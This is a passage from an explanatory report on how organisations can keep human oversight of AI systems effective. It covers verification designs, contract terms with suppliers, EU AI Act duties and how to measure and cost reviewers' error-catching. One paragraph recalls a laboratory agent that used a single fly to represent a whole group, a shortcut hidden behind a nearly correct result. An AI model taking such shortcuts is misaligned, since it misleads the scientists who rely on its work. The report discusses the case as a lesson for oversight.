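People found the forcing designs more complex. On average they liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. An employer who chose the highest-rated tool might therefore get one that makes errors harder to catch.

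Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier question of which ingredient to remove.

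Psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that he expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such obstacles better than consumers, who tend to abandon tools that demand effort. Employers can also limit the effort. For example, a lawyer could write down which clauses of a contract worry her before seeing the AI's review, instead of first reviewing the whole contract herself. Nobody seems to have tested this shorter version.

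Another approach is to have people judge the evidence themselves before they see the AI's verdict. In the experiment on health claims described earlier, this did not make people measurably better at judging new claims a week later. The case for changing the order of work therefore rests on the errors people catch while using the AI, not on what they learn for later. Trattner notes that this design changes several things at once, including effort and time spent with the sources, so even a clear benefit would not show which of them mattered.

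### Getting people to verify

Many chatbots already link to their sources or remind people to check, but a reminder alone may do little. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that cues to verify information did not make people more likely to do so, and that highly credible sources made them less likely. People verified mainly when they already doubted the information. They are therefore less likely to check fluent errors, which give them no reason to doubt.

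In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an online experiment with four versions of a chatbot. One had no verification feature, one had a cue that verification was possible, one required people to take a verification step, and one made that step optional. According to Trattner, the versions with a required or optional step reduced people's trust in a misleading assistant and made it seem less credible.

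Lower trust was appropriate here because the assistant was misleading. The experiment did not vary the assistant's accuracy, so people might have become just as suspicious of a reliable one. It also measured trust and credibility only at the time, but did not test whether people later got better at finding errors.

Verification features can also increase trust. Xu et al. (2026) tested indicators that let people see at a glance how an AI's statements relate to sources. In their initial results, people who had the indicators looked at more citations and sources, and trusted the AI more. The extra trust is justified if the sources support what the AI wrote. An employer could include some citations that do not support the text and test whether staff trust those statements less.

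### What a buyer can ask of a supplier

Some of the information that people need to judge an AI system is available only from the company that sells it. A buyer can ask for four things in the contract:

| Term | What the supplier should provide | What the buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by type of task | Numbers of test cases and errors for each type | Estimate accuracy on its own mix of work and decide which cases people should take over |
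| Notice of changes | The date and nature of each change, including changes to standing instructions, and time to keep using the old version | Rerun saved cases before staff rely on the new version |
| Readable records of an agent's actions | The steps, files, tools and assumptions behind each part of the result | Trace a suspicious figure to the step that produced it |
| Access after an incident | Full logs, a minimum period for keeping them, and permission for an independent assessment | Find out what happened without depending on the supplier's goodwill |

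An error rate can be based on too few test cases to be precise. If a supplier tests a system on 30 unusual cases and reports 60% accuracy, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 77%. With 300 cases, the range narrows to about 54% to 66%.

Providers may break a promise to give notice, as Facchini found, so a buyer also needs its own saved cases to run on a schedule, even if the supplier has announced nothing. Small firms on a standard subscription usually can't negotiate terms, but they can keep saved cases and choose a supplier that publishes more.

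Passi and Singh suggest making records readable by letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They would also vary the detail, with full records for an expert doing high-stakes work and alerts and short summaries for a novice. But the studies of computer-using agents found that clearer records do not always help people find more errors. Before buying a system, an organisation could give its own staff a record containing a known error and see how many find it.

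### Giving overseers time and authority

A record is useful only if someone has the time to read it and the power to act on it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh make three recommendations to organisations that use agents:

1. *Secure audit rights and report incidents.* The organisation makes access to logs and independent assessment a condition of adopting an agent. It decides beforehand what counts as an incident, how staff report one, and who can demand disclosure. Incidents include unsound methods and results that nobody can reproduce, as well as security breaches.
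2. *Give the responsible people authority and resources.* The organisation specifies who may stop an agent, withdraw its access, order a rerun, inspect its steps or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. These people get time, training and staff for the work instead of fitting it around a full workload.
3. *Oversee agents at several levels.* Users have controls, teams have review practices and someone to take problems to, and the organisation carries out audits. In high-stakes sectors, regulators or professional bodies may also be involved.

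The case of the agent that used one fly to represent a whole group shows how these recommendations would work together. Under the first, the laboratory would record an incident even though the average speed was nearly right. Under the second, the biologist could order a rerun on other data and hold back the result until the rerun was finished. Under the third, the laboratory would look for the same shortcut in other teams' results, which the biologist could hardly do alone.

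Passi and Singh based their recommendations on fieldwork and interviews, and did not test whether organisations that follow the recommendations catch more errors. The second is the most expensive because it requires paying for the overseers' time, but the other two seem unlikely to work without it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some of these practices compulsory. Article 4 of the AI Act, the rule on AI literacy described earlier, already applies. It originally required organisations to *ensure* that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to support AI literacy, on the grounds that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and had already collected more than 40 AI literacy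 initiatives from companies and public bodies.

Stricter rules will apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
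- interpret the output correctly;
- override the output or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

A general warning about automation bias was not enough for most of the Berlin students, so employers may need to do more than warn their staff about it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. Before using a high-risk system in a workplace, employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

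Organisations that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. If the supplier holds the logs, the buyer needs a contract term that gives it access. Six months may also be too short for errors that surface slowly, such as a security hole in a program.

The 2026 amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

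By law, buyers will get some of the information in the table above. The instructions for a high-risk system must include its capabilities, limitations and level of accuracy, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The amendments also require some suppliers to disclose "known limitations and failure modes", but only to a company that takes over legal responsibility for the system, for example by turning it into a high-risk one. An employer that only uses the system has to ask the supplier for this information.

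Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. An employer could appoint a trained person with full authority, keep every log, and still not know whether that person catches one error in ten or nine in ten.

### Measuring whether people catch errors

Measurement is necessary partly because sensible-looking changes often fail. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which a change to the system or task helped people rely on AI appropriately, five in which it did harm, and six in which it had no clear effect.

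An organisation could measure its own situation as follows:

1. *Establish the right answers.* Specialists check a sample of AI outputs, including some planted errors, without knowing what the reviewers decided.
2. *Count wrong and right outputs separately.* The organisation records what share of the wrong outputs reviewers rejected and what share of the right ones they accepted.
3. *Have some reviewers do the same cases without AI.* Comparing the two groups shows whether reviewers miss errors because they lack skill or because the AI sways them.
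4. *Test people later.* A week or two after using the AI, or longer, staff work on new cases without it.
5. *Repeat the measurements after each update.*

The second step matters because an average can hide large differences. Suppose that two teams each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Right outputs made wrong | 0 of 950 | 30 of 950 |
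| Errors left | 50 | 50 |
| Final accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% |

Team A accepts everything, so the employer is paying for a review that has no effect. Team B can find errors but also changes some right answers to wrong ones, so it needs to learn which cases to leave alone. An employer who saw only the 95% figure would treat both teams the same.

Usage counts are even worse, because someone who accepts every output gets through more of them and may use the AI most. Satisfaction can also mislead, as the meal experiment showed.

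For the third step, it is safer to have different people, chosen at random, do the cases without AI than to ask each reviewer for an answer before revealing the AI's. Answering first may itself make reviewers think harder, so their answers could be better than in their ordinary work.

In the later test, the organisation should specify which other resources people may use, as Trattner recommends, because judging a claim with web search takes different skills from judging it without. If staff take the test remotely, the organisation should record how it checked that they did not use AI. Each test also gives people practice, which may partly explain a rising score. Comparing staff who use AI in their work with similar colleagues who took the same tests but do not would help to show how much of the change comes from practice.

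An organisation needs a large sample of AI errors to tell whether its reviewers are catching a smaller share of them. If reviewers catch 60% of errors before an update and 45% afterwards, the organisation needs about 170 wrong outputs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers would have to check about 17,000 ordinary outputs in each period to encounter that many errors, so all but the largest organisations would have to plant errors or combine their results with those of other organisations.

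### When a check costs more than it saves

All this checking uses up time that the AI was supposed to save. Leaving aside the time it takes to correct an error, checking an output is worth it if

error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of a check.

Suppose that a check takes ten minutes and costs $10. The table shows how expensive an error has to be before checking pays:

| Error rate | Catch rate | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
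|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | $33 |
| 5% | 60% | $333 |
| 1% | 60% | $1,667 |
| 1% | 30% | $3,333 |
| 0.1% | 60% | $16,667 |

The first row shows the value of knowing a failure pattern. If the AI gets half of one kind of case wrong, that kind is worth checking even when each error costs little. In the fourth row, reviewers are tired or badly trained, so the check costs the same but finds half as many errors. It is then worthwhile only if each error costs at least twice as much.

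Checks can also do harm. If reviewers sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones, and both kinds of error cost the same, checking improves the results only if

error rate × catch rate > share of outputs that are right × share of those that reviewers spoil.

If 1% of an AI's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, reviewers who spoil more than about 0.6% of the right outputs make the results worse, even if their time costs nothing. Team B spoils about 3% of the right outputs, and it breaks even in the example only because 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong. With a more accurate AI, Team B's reviews would do more harm than good.

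Checking every output therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves, unless errors are very expensive. But an organisation that stops checking altogether will not know if the error rate has gone up. After an update, a reviewer could check 50 outputs at random, which takes about eight hours. If the error rate had risen from 1% to 5% and she caught 60% of errors, she would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. She would have a 26% chance even if the rate were still 1%, so a single error would be a reason to check more outputs rather than withdraw the system.
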